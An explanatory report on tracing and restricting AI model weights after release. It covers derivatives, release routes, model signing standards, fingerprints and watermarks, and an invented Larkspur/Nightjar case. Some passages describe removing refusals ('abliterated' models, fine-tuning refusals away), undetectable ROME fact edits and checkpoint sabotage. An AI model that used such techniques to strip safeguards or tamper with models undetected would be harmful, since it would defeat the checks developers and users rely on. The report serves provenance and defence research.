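# Tracking and restricting AI model weights after they leave their developer

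## Weights, derivatives and the ways a model leaves its developer

A trained AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others give them to a business partner or publish them for anyone to download. Weights published this way are called open weights.

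Whoever receives a model's weights can train them further, combine them with those of other models, shrink them and put the result online under a new name. In 2026, for example, the software company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built from the open weights of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Tracking weights means being able to establish afterwards where such a model came from. Restricting them means limiting what recipients do with them, by law or by engineering.

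People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licence conditions.

### What is in a weights file

Many leading models now come in a format named safetensors, which Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public repository of models, introduced in 2022. A safetensors file begins with a number giving the length of its header. The header follows in readable text and lists every block of weights in the model, with its name, shape, numerical type and position in the file. The weights fill the rest of the file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) explains that the header lets software find and load one block without reading the whole file.

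The safetensors format stores only numbers and their labels. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) traces this to a security problem with older formats, which could carry executable code, so opening a stranger's model could run a stranger's program. Because a safetensors file contains no code, it also cannot check a licence, report who is running it or expire on a given date. Any such function has to be built into the software that loads the file, and the person holding the file chooses that software.

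The file isn't especially large either. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) put a model with 7 billion weights at roughly 15 gigabytes in *modelDNA*, which describes their tool for detecting where a model came from. That is about two bytes per weight, and it fits on a cheap memory stick.

### What people do to weights

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights, and the model it was made from is the base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, had its annotators count a model as derived if it took over existing weights and then went through more training, quantization or merging. Sharing an architecture or some code was not enough. This definition is sensible because the weights hold the result of training, which is the expensive part of making a model.

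**Full fine-tuning** continues training on new data and can change every weight. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the result is W + Δ, where Δ is usually small compared with W. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research that found that the overall direction of a base model's weights, treated as one long list of numbers, barely changes during the usual instruction and preference training. The new file has the same size and layout as the old one, and most of its numbers are slightly different.

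**An adapter** leaves W unchanged and adds a small set of new parameters that change the model's behaviour. In the common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the change to each matrix is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, they hold 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. People can share the adapter as a separate file, which contains none of the base model's weights and is useless without them. They can also add BA to W and save the sum, which produces a file that looks like any other fine-tuned model.

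**Merging** combines the weights of several models into one. A typical recipe is

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B),

where B here is the shared base, W₁ and W₂ are two fine-tuned versions of it, and the λs set how much of each to mix in. This takes no training data and little computing power. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, all the mainstream methods are linear combinations of this sort or close to it. A merged model has more than one parent, which turns a tidy family tree into a network.

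**Pruning** removes weights that contribute little, either by setting them to zero or by cutting whole rows or layers. Removing layers changes the file's layout, which makes the model harder to compare with its base. For example, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool cannot use its layer-by-layer measures on two models with different numbers of layers.

**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. The usual method splits the weights into blocks and stores one scaling factor per block and a small whole number per weight. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a 4.4-gigabyte, 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a French open-weight model. The copy's stored bytes were completely different from the original's, but the model was almost the same. It scored 0.998 against the original on a similarity scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, while an unrelated model of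 the same shape scored 0.003.

People also apply these operations to models that are already derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face using the parentage that uploaders declared. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's release, of which five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantized copies. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own.

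In **distillation**, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student receives none of the teacher's weights and can differ from it in size and architecture. Distillation requires only access to the teacher's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights have never left their developer. Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, even in principle, which is why Bin Adil and Aamir exclude it from their tool's scope.

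### The routes out

The standard account of how developers release models is *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face. It sets out six levels of access between fully closed and fully open. Tracking and restriction depend mainly on who ends up holding the weights, and by that measure there are five routes, listed from the most developer control to the least.

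| Route | Who can see how people use it | Who can change the weights | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | The developer | The developer; customers only through a fine-tuning service it offers | The developer, account by account |
| Cloud partner's hosting | The partner | The partner, which holds a copy | The partner, for each customer; the developer, by ending the arrangement |
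| Delivery under contract | The recipient | The recipient | The developer can end the right to use, then depends on the recipient to delete |
| Gated download | Each recipient | Each recipient | The developer can refuse new applicants; existing copies stay |
| Open download | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone | Nobody; a platform can remove its own copy |

A developer that serves a model through its own interface can log requests, limit their rate and close accounts. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic running the models itself. But customers who can fine-tune a model through the interface can sometimes train away its refusals without access to its weights, as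 Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

A cloud partner takes over much of this, including the ability to see how the model is used. On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business AWS offers other companies' models, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore see neither the logs nor customers' prompts. AWS polices use itself, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of its own terms and the developer's, with suspension as the sanction.

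A developer can require more than that. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to its Claude Fable 5 models, so AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, except for some eligible business customers, and its staff may review them. The content still does not go to Anthropic under the rules in AWS's *Data retention*. This is all AWS's account of its own service, and a developer needs a contractual right to verify it.

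Delivery under contract puts the model's weights on the customer's machines. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a developer that chooses how to release each model by its size. The smallest version, with 5 billion parameters, has open weights. The developer offers the two larger versions through an interface, and in select cases lets organisations run them on their own if they pass a review of their deployment, security and policies. After delivery, the developer relies on the customer to report how the model is used.

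In a gated download, people apply and the developer approves them one at a time. Solaiman considered this a real barrier but an unreliable technical control, because researchers share files within their own circles. Her example of a leak is Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer, Stability AI, planned to offer a hosted version first and release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

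Open download is the only route that a developer cannot reverse. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined users can find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Some people who have the weights instead remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the term for models altered in this way.

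Developers can release a model in stages, starting with the most restricted route. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to wider use through an interface, and became a public download only after safety evaluations. This gives developers time to find problems before the weights are public, but it doesn't help them control copies afterward.

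A model can also be available as a hosted service and as downloadable weights at the same time. Microsoft's catalogue entry *FW Kimi K2.5* offers Moonshot AI's published model as a hosted service run with Fireworks AI, and customer data passes between Microsoft and Fireworks. Customers can also download the same model and run it themselves.

### Hashes, signatures, licences and contracts

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a matching code. Matching hashes are therefore very strong evidence of an exact copy, but different hashes show only that the files differ somewhere, as a base model and its quantized copy do.

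A digital signature links a file to its signer. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The check is reliable only if the secret key stays secret. It also doesn't show whether a signed statement is true, so a company can sign a false statement about where its model came from and the signature will still be valid.

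People tend to confuse two legal instruments, copyright licences and contracts. A copyright licence lets others copy or adapt a work on certain conditions, and someone who goes outside those conditions may be infringing copyright even if they have never dealt with the owner. This requires the work to be protected by copyright, and lawyers dispute whether weights are. A contract is an exchange of promises that doesn't depend on copyright but generally binds only those who agreed to it. One document can be both a licence and a contract. Open-weight licences are increasingly custom-made, according to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, and may limit commercial use, redistribution or the training of competing models.

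### An invented example

Larkspur is an invented model, as are the companies and people around it. It has 30 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. It is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who repair programs and people who break into them. That makes it a dual-use model, one with serious civilian uses that could also give substantial help with weapons, cyberattacks or similar harm.

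The developer delivers the weights, a file of about 60 gigabytes, to a hosting partner under a signed contract. It also publishes them under a licence that forbids use in cyberattacks. The partner fine-tunes its copy on 2 billion tokens of customer data. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the file, even though it uses only 1/7,500 as much text as the original training.

Meanwhile, a stranger downloads the public copy, merges it with somebody else's fine-tuned version of Larkspur and quantizes the result to 4 bits, which shrinks it to about 18 gigabytes. The stranger uploads it as "Nightjar" without mentioning Larkspur.

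The developer can use its hash to confirm that the partner received the right file, but the hash won't match the partner's fine-tuned version or Nightjar. The developer has a contract with the partner, which has a business to lose, but none with the stranger, who may be impossible to identify. Can anyone prove that Nightjar descends from Larkspur to someone who doesn't want to believe it? And can the developer limit what the partner or the stranger does with weights on machines it doesn't control?

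## Recording where a model came from

The best time to record a model's origins is during its development. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* warns that details such as the training data and the parent model may be unavailable once the model is in use. Google (2023) proposed adopting digital signatures and build records from ordinary software, because inspecting a model isn't enough to show whether somebody has tampered with it.

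The most developed result is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard way of signing models. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025 and noted that sites such as Hugging Face offered no way to trace a model back to its creator.

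### Signing a model, step by step

A published model is usually a folder containing a configuration file, a tokenizer, and the weights, which are often split across several files. The signing tool first computes a hash of each file, normally with SHA-256. It can also hash portions of a very large file in parallel.

The tool then writes a manifest, a list of the files and their hashes. The developer signs only this list, so a signature on a few kilobytes of text covers all 60 gigabytes of Larkspur. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, users could mix signed files that don't belong together, and each would still pass its own check.

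The tool saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one small file, which the developer uploads with the weights. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a separate file leaves the model unchanged. Signing therefore works with any weights format.

To verify the model, a recipient runs the same tool, which checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. In a demonstration with Granite 3.2, a small IBM language model, Red Hat deleted the configuration file but left the weights unchanged, and verification failed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends that users verify a model after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it.

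### Signing with a login

A developer can sign with an ordinary secret key but then has to guard it for years, because a thief who copies it can sign anything in the developer's name. OMS supports such keys, but its makers recommend Sigstore, a free public service that replaces the long-lived key with a login.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the signing procedure. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a signing key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in a public log, where people can add entries but not remove them. The log returns a proof of the entry, which the tool saves in the signature file. Anyone can use this proof to check the signature after the certificate has expired.

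An automated training or release process can have its own signing identity. Its signature is better evidence than one from an employee's account, as long as employees can't easily change what the process signs.

The verifier has to know which identity to expect, because anyone with an email account can produce a valid signature. IBM's *Signature verification*, for instance, tells users of its Granite models to look for one particular IBM address, confirmed by IBM's own login service. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group and now works at OpenAI, points out that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta. Security researchers run others to show that a familiar account name doesn't prove who published a model.

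The log helps a company discover misuse of its identity but cannot prevent it. If somebody takes over the developer's account and signs a tampered model, the signature will be valid, and the developer will find the entry only by watching the log. This is why *Model Transparency*, the documentation for Red Hat's version of the tool, tells signers to monitor the log. A dated entry is also good evidence that Larkspur's developer had those exact weights by that day, which could matter in a dispute about which of two related models came first.

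### When somebody changes the model

Any change to a file changes its hash, so the developer's signature fails on a copy of Larkspur that has been fine-tuned or quantized, or that has a harmless correction to its configuration file. The signature remains valid for the original files, but a failed check doesn't show whether an attacker tampered with the files or a customer legitimately modified them.

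To record where a modified model came from, whoever changed it can sign the new files and add a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains the parent model's hash. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signable claim. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Provenance claims form a chain when the input hash in one matches the output hash in another.

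OMS does not yet do this well. The current format allows one claim per file, and Maruseac told OpenSSF in July 2026 that a model with a long history could end up with tens of separate files. Version 2 is meant to put all the claims in one file, including the claim that one model is a quantized copy of another, but it can't be released until his group agrees on the format. One proposal would give each signature its own line in a text file, but a seller could then delete the line for an inconvenient parent model and leave every other signature valid. In March, Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026) announced a newer OpenSSF group that is working on the whole history of a model.

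A more detailed scheme comes from outside OpenSSF. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes signed records that run from the training data to each answer the model gives. The record for a quantized model includes:

- the hashes of the original weights and of the new file
- the quantization method, with the name and hash of the software
- the rounding error in each layer, because an unusually large error may be a sign of tampering.

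Sharif's draft, however, has no equivalent record for fine-tuning. Its record for ordinary weights links to the training data but has no field for a parent model, so the scheme cannot properly describe the partner's version of Larkspur. The draft is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, and is not itself an IETF standard. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and this one was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

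### Other ways to record a model's origins

Software companies often supply a bill of materials, a structured list of a product's components. An AI bill of materials also covers models, datasets and training. The two main software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for AI. However, in *Unpacking AI's black box*, Grác and Ukrop found no widely adopted standard for AI bills of materials. They note that SPDX has a field for the energy used in training but none for the number of computing operations, which some European rules depend on. The research organisation MITRE is leading work on another standard that should support both formats.

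A bill of materials need not be signed. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker could change the hashes inside them. A developer can fix this by signing the file separately. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that developers record facts about a release, such as its file format and security scans, in a CycloneDX file and bundle it with signatures. Signed statements tied to the model's hash would cover the training data, code and settings. This is a position paper, and the authors have not yet tested the system.

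SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a piece of software was built and from what. OpenSSF gave it "Graduated" status, a mark of maturity, in early 2026. It is less mature for models, and Tan and colleagues argue that it largely overlooks where data came from and how models change over time.

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, makes a standard for recording the history of images and video. Its guidance also covers models and handles derivatives more directly than the other formats. A signed manifest for a fine-tuned model or an adapter lists two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each with a web address and a hash. The manifest can also record whether the developer allows others to train models on the model's outputs, although nothing in the file enforces this. The guidance has no section on merging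 models.

Hugging Face takes a much simpler approach. An uploader can enter the names of the base model and the training datasets on the model's page, and Laufer and colleagues drew their family tree from these entries. The fields are optional, and only 7.1% of models there have any training datasets listed.

| Format | What it can record about origins | Signature | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
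| OMS, version 1 | The model's own files | Always | Who signed these exact files |
| CycloneDX and SPDX | Parent models, data and components | Optional | What the author of the list claimed; with a signature, also who that was |
| SLSA | The build process and its inputs | Usual | Who vouches for that account of the build |
| C2PA | Base model and dataset, with hashes | Always | Who vouches for that exact parent |
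| Hugging Face fields | Names of the base model and datasets | None | What the uploader typed |

None of these formats can prove that one model really descends from another.

### The records for Larkspur

Suppose the partner fine-tunes Larkspur and then makes a 4-bit copy of the result, which is cheaper to run. A complete history needs three signed records. The hashes below are shortened. Each is the hash of a whole manifest, so it identifies all the files in a model.

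| | Larkspur | Partner's fine-tuned model | Partner's 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 7c1e… | a94f… | 03bd… |
| Parent's hash | None | 7c1e… | a94f… |
| Process | Training from scratch | Full fine-tuning | Quantization, with the name and hash of the software |
| Data source | 15 trillion tokens of web text and code | 2 billion tokens of customer data | None |
| Training compute | 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations | 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations | None |
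| Licence | Public licence that forbids cyberattacks; separate contract for the partner | Partner's contract with the developer | Partner's contract with the developer |
| Signer | Developer's release system | Partner's training system | Partner's release system |

The compute figures use a common estimate of six operations per weight per token. For Larkspur that is 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion.

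A verifier who receives the 4-bit copy first hashes it and checks the partner's signature on its record. The record lists the parent's hash as a94f, so the verifier finds the record with that hash and checks its signature too. That record leads to 7c1e and the developer's signature. The verifier doesn't need the larger models, because the hashes connect the records.

If the middle record is missing, the verifier can still establish that the partner signed the 4-bit copy and claimed to have made it from a model with the hash a94f. The developer's record for Larkspur is still valid. But nothing connects a94f to 7c1e, so the partner could have started from an unrelated model. The data and compute used for the fine-tuning are also unknown.

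The verifier can recover part of the chain by obtaining the fine-tuned model, whose hash should be a94f, and repeating the quantization with the same software. If the software always gives the same output, the result should match the 4-bit copy exactly. A match proves that step without requiring the verifier to trust the partner. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because the customer data are confidential and training on many processors rarely produces exactly the same numbers twice.

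Losing Larkspur's own record would do less damage. The weights are public, so anyone could hash a downloaded copy and match it to the parent's hash in the partner's record. The verifier would lose the developer's signed account of the data and compute but would still know which file the partner had named as the parent.

Organisations have to decide how to handle models with incomplete histories, which will be common for years. CoSAI suggests keeping whatever partial checks are possible. Tan and colleagues would quarantine a model that lacks sufficient evidence until a person has reviewed it. Their approach is safer for a dual-use model, but it could hold up many harmless ones.

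### False parents, unlawful data and unsafe models

A signed record passes every check even if it names a false parent or no parent, and CoSAI accepts this limit. Under its approach, verifiers decide whose claims to believe and stop trusting signers who turn out to have lied. This gives the partner a reason to be honest, since it has a reputation and a contract to protect, but does little to deter the stranger behind Nightjar, who can sign the next model with a new email address.

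CoSAI also presents signing as protection for intellectual property. If a developer signs everything it releases, others cannot easily pass off their own models as the developer's. Signing does nothing to stop the reverse, as in the Nightjar case, where somebody passes off the developer's model as their own.

Checking a model's claimed parent therefore requires looking at the weights. Grác and Ukrop suggest comparing the two models layer by layer. They expect fine-tuning to change the later layers most, so large differences in the early layers would cast doubt on the claim. This validation is still a research project at Red Hat.

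Records of training data have a similar weakness. In Sharif's scheme, the developer hashes every document, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single code remains, forming a Merkle tree. The developer can later prove that a particular document was on the list without revealing the others. But the developer chose which documents to list, so a document's absence doesn't prove that the model never trained on it. Sharif also includes a field for whether all the data were licensed, which the developer fills in. Signing the record makes it harder for the developer to deny having made that statement, but doesn't verify it.

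A valid signature also does not mean that a model is safe. Google's main stated assumption is that nobody has compromised the systems that train the model. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Training then restarted from the damaged copy. A signature added at the end would still have been valid for the damaged model. Recording each checkpoint and its parent, as C2PA recommends, would at least help investigators find where the problem began.

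Some tampering is also very hard to detect. Grác and Ukrop describe ROME, a technique that changes a single fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by altering a relatively small number of weights. Its inventors demonstrated it on GPT-2, an old and small model, and it doesn't always work, but Grác and Ukrop know of no way to detect it. A signature won't reveal the change if the person who made it also signed the model, because the signature only confirms that the weights are the ones that person intended to publish.

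### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has the broadest programme. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its examples include Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, so the signature identifies the publisher and not necessarily the maker. Users download NVIDIA's certificate from the catalogue's own service. An attacker who controlled that service could therefore replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and users could not detect the change unless they had kept an earlier copy of the certificate.

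Perhaps few people check these signatures. NVIDIA's NIM software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that users run themselves.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried to make signing automatic. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload with the identity of the uploader's account and then displays the result. The signature shows who uploaded the model but not what happened to it beforehand. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but still labels the feature experimental.

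Adoption elsewhere remains uneven. In July 2026 Maruseac still listed model-sharing sites, training software and tools such as Ollama, which downloads and runs models on personal computers, as needing to add support. The abstract for a talk at an OpenSSF (2026) event in October describes AI models as still outside the established systems for recording where software comes from, with gaps that include unsigned files and fragmented lineage.

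Maruseac hopes that software such as PyTorch, which many developers use to train and run models, will eventually check signatures automatically and refuse to load a model that fails the check. This would protect people who never think to check. Someone who wanted to run an unsigned copy of Larkspur could still use software without the check.

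## Planting a fingerprint before release

The stranger behind Nightjar can leave Larkspur out of every record, so Larkspur's developer needs evidence that stays in the weights when somebody copies them. One option is a planted fingerprint, a secret behaviour or pattern that the developer puts into the weights before release. The developer can train the model to give particular replies to secret prompts, or add a statistical pattern to the weights themselves. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* that planted fingerprints cannot help with models that are already public.

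### Secret prompts

The developer chooses a set of prompts, picks an unusual reply to each, and fine-tunes the model until it gives those replies. To check a suspect model, the developer sends it the prompts and counts the matches. The check requires only the access any customer has, so it works on a chat service whose operator keeps the weights private.

Xu and colleagues introduced an early version for language models, Instructional Fingerprinting, in 2024. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., 2025) describes its prompts as random sequences of tokens. Ordinary users never type such strings, so training on them barely affects the model's normal answers, and later fine-tuning tends to preserve the model's trained responses to them. But a company hosting the model can easily recognise that these prompts aren't customers' questions.

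Prompts in natural English are harder to spot. Other researchers had paired them with random replies, which forces the model to learn very unlikely responses. When Nasery and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on 1,024 such pairs, the model still gave only 8.9% of the replies after later fine-tuning. It averaged 55.8 on six standard benchmarks.

Their own method chooses replies that are uncommon but plausible. It ranks the model's possible next words, skips the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. For example, given the prompt "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", the marked model continues with "as" instead of the more usual "in". During training, they repeatedly pull the weights back towards those of the original model and mix in ordinary text that the original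 generated. With 1,024 of these prompt-and-reply pairs, the benchmark average was 61.1, and 77% of the replies survived the same fine-tuning.

Nasery and colleagues fitted 24,576 pairs into the model without a significant loss of quality, whereas earlier methods could fit a few hundred at most. But the marked versions of Mistral 7B, Gemma 9B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B lost about 5% of their benchmark score.

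A developer needs many pairs because using a prompt may reveal it. Nasery and colleagues assume that every prompt becomes public, and therefore useless, after one test. At 100 prompts per test, 24,576 pairs would last about 245 tests.

Ordinary use can also hide the replies. Companies that host a model often add standing instructions to whatever the customer types, and adding these instructions cut the share of recognised fingerprints from 99% to 55%. Including examples of such instructions in the fingerprint training raised it to 98.5%.

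### How many matches are enough

Suppose the developer tests Nightjar with 100 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving each expected reply. The probability of 8 or more matches is

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.001ⁱ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 8 to 100.

This comes to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, or roughly 2 in 10 trillion. Even if Nightjar had lost 92 of the 100 replies, the remaining eight would still be very strong evidence.

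The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and it may be too low for plausible replies. Before fingerprinting, the Llama model used by Nasery and colleagues gave the secret replies with an average probability of 0.014. If every prompt had that chance of a match, 8 or more matches would occur in about 1 in 11,000 tests.

The calculation also assumes that the matches are independent, so one accidental match doesn't make another more likely. Suppose instead that the prompts fall into ten groups of ten similar questions, and a model that matches one prompt in a group matches them all. Each prompt still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accidental match, but one matching group now produces ten matches, so the probability of 8 or more rises to about 1%. The developer should therefore use varied prompts and test them on many unrelated models before accusing anyone. Nasery and colleagues included 14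 unmarked public models in their tests.

They also offer a guarantee that assumes nothing about the suspect model. If the developer picks each reply at random from k candidates and keeps the choice secret, no unrelated model can have more than a 1-in-k chance of matching it. The developer's separate random choices also make the matches independent. For M prompts, the probability of at least m accidental matches is then at most

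exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²), when m is greater than M/k.

With 100 prompts and three candidates for each, a model would get 60 matches by chance less than once in a million tests. Eight matches would prove nothing under this rule, because a model could get 33 by chance.

A dishonest developer could search somebody else's model for odd replies and claim to have planted them. Nasery and colleagues suggest choosing each reply by hashing the prompt with a secret key, so that the developer can't pick convenient replies afterwards. The developer could also put a hash of the whole list of prompts and replies in a public log before release and reveal the list only in a dispute.

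### Patterns in the weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a small random number to each weight in part of one layer. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the full list, ξ, is the secret key. Adding them takes no training and doesn't slow the model down.

To check a piece of text, the developer runs it through the original, unmarked model and calculates the gradient g, the direction in which the layer's weights would have to move to make that text more likely. The score is

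ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖),

which measures how closely that direction lines up with the secret noise. Text from the marked model tends to score high. If the text has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve whoever wrote it, so a score above 1.64 has a 5% chance of being a false alarm and one above 3.09 has a 0.1% chance.

The developer needs its own original weights, the key and some text from the suspect model. It doesn't have to query that model or know what prompt produced the text. Checking 1,000 tokens takes less than a second, and longer texts are easier to recognise. Predictable text is harder to recognise because the model has fewer ways to word it.

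Block and colleagues found almost no loss of quality in three small models. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.0% to 61.1%, while Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini improved slightly. All three changes were small enough to be measurement error.

Another design trains a pattern into the model. A secret rule divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, and the model learns to use the favoured ones a little more often. A checker who has the rule can then look for the pattern by counting the favoured tokens in a text, without needing the developer's weights.

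Both methods mark the text that a model writes, which Block and colleagues distinguish from marking the model itself. The difference matters when investigating who copied the weights. Nasery and colleagues cite research showing that text watermarks can pass from a teacher model to a student model through distillation, so a rival's service may produce marked text even if the rival never had the weights.

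### What survives fine-tuning, merging and quantization

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested patterns of this kind on Llama 2 7B. They marked the model, modified it in common ways and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. They counted how many the checker recognised with its false alarm rate set to 5%. The table compares two of their marks with the secret prompts that Nasery and colleagues planted in Llama 3.1 8B.

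| Change to the model | Secret prompts still answered | GaussMark passages recognised | Favoured-token passages recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization | Not tested | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with an unmarked model | 61–74% | 68% | 50% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77% | 48% after 500 steps, 29% after 2,500 | 35% after 500 steps, 22% after 2,500 |

Quantization does little harm to the text marks because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning does far more harm, and the amount depends on the data. The table's fine-tuning results for text marks come from training on general web text. After 2,500 steps on mathematics instead, the checker still recognised 66% of GaussMark passages on general subjects. Few marks of any kind survived a merge in which an unmarked model supplied most of the weights. When the marked model contributed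 a fifth, only about 11% of the secret prompts worked.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that none of the text marks is durable, but their standard is strict because they want to recognise every passage that a model writes. Larkspur's developer has an easier task, since it can collect 100 passages from Nightjar and count how many are recognised. A count of 29 would be far above the five expected by chance. The developer would have to choose varied passages, because similar texts have similar gradients and can cause false alarms together.

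The newest of these experiments, *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026), aims to make the favoured-token mark survive merging. At each training step, the researchers temporarily merge the marked model with its unmarked original, in random proportions, and adjust the marked model so that even the mixture shows the pattern. Before any merge, the detector recognised 98.0% of English passages from this version and 98.7% from the standard one, with false alarms held to 1%. After merges by one common method, the new version's recognition rate was higher than the standard one's by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The researchers also tested GaussMark without this protection, and its recognition rate fell from about 89% to 34% in an equal merge.

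In Scharff and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning still cut recognition from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the new training data, and to 28–40% on other subjects. Merging two fine-tuned descendants of the marked model recovered some of this loss, because both still carried traces of the same pattern. That is encouraging for Larkspur, since both of Nightjar's parents descend from the public release. But the tests used models of 3 and 8 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to one of 30 billion.

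### A different mark for each recipient

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, then wrote on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. He did not explain how the watermark worked or whether it had identified the customer. If every customer had received the same watermark, it could have shown only that the model came from Mistral.

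To find out whose copy leaked, a developer has to mark each copy differently. The simplest way is to make each copy give telltale replies to its own set of secret prompts. However, recipients who compare their copies can find prompts that get different replies and avoid giving the telltale ones.

Nasery and colleagues respond by assigning each prompt to a random selection of copies. Each time a leaked model gives the planted reply to a prompt, every copy that was assigned that prompt gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source. In one experiment, they used 2,048 copies and 2,048 prompts, and gave each copy each prompt with probability 0.243. The leaked copy would contain about 498 prompts, and any other copy would share about 121 of those.

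If three recipients collude, they will have about 29 prompts in common. Their models all give the same secret reply to these prompts, so the colluders can't find them by comparing outputs. An innocent recipient's copy would have only about seven of the 29. In simulations with more than 2,048 prompts, Nasery and colleagues almost always identified one of the three colluders, but the method isn't guaranteed to find all of them.

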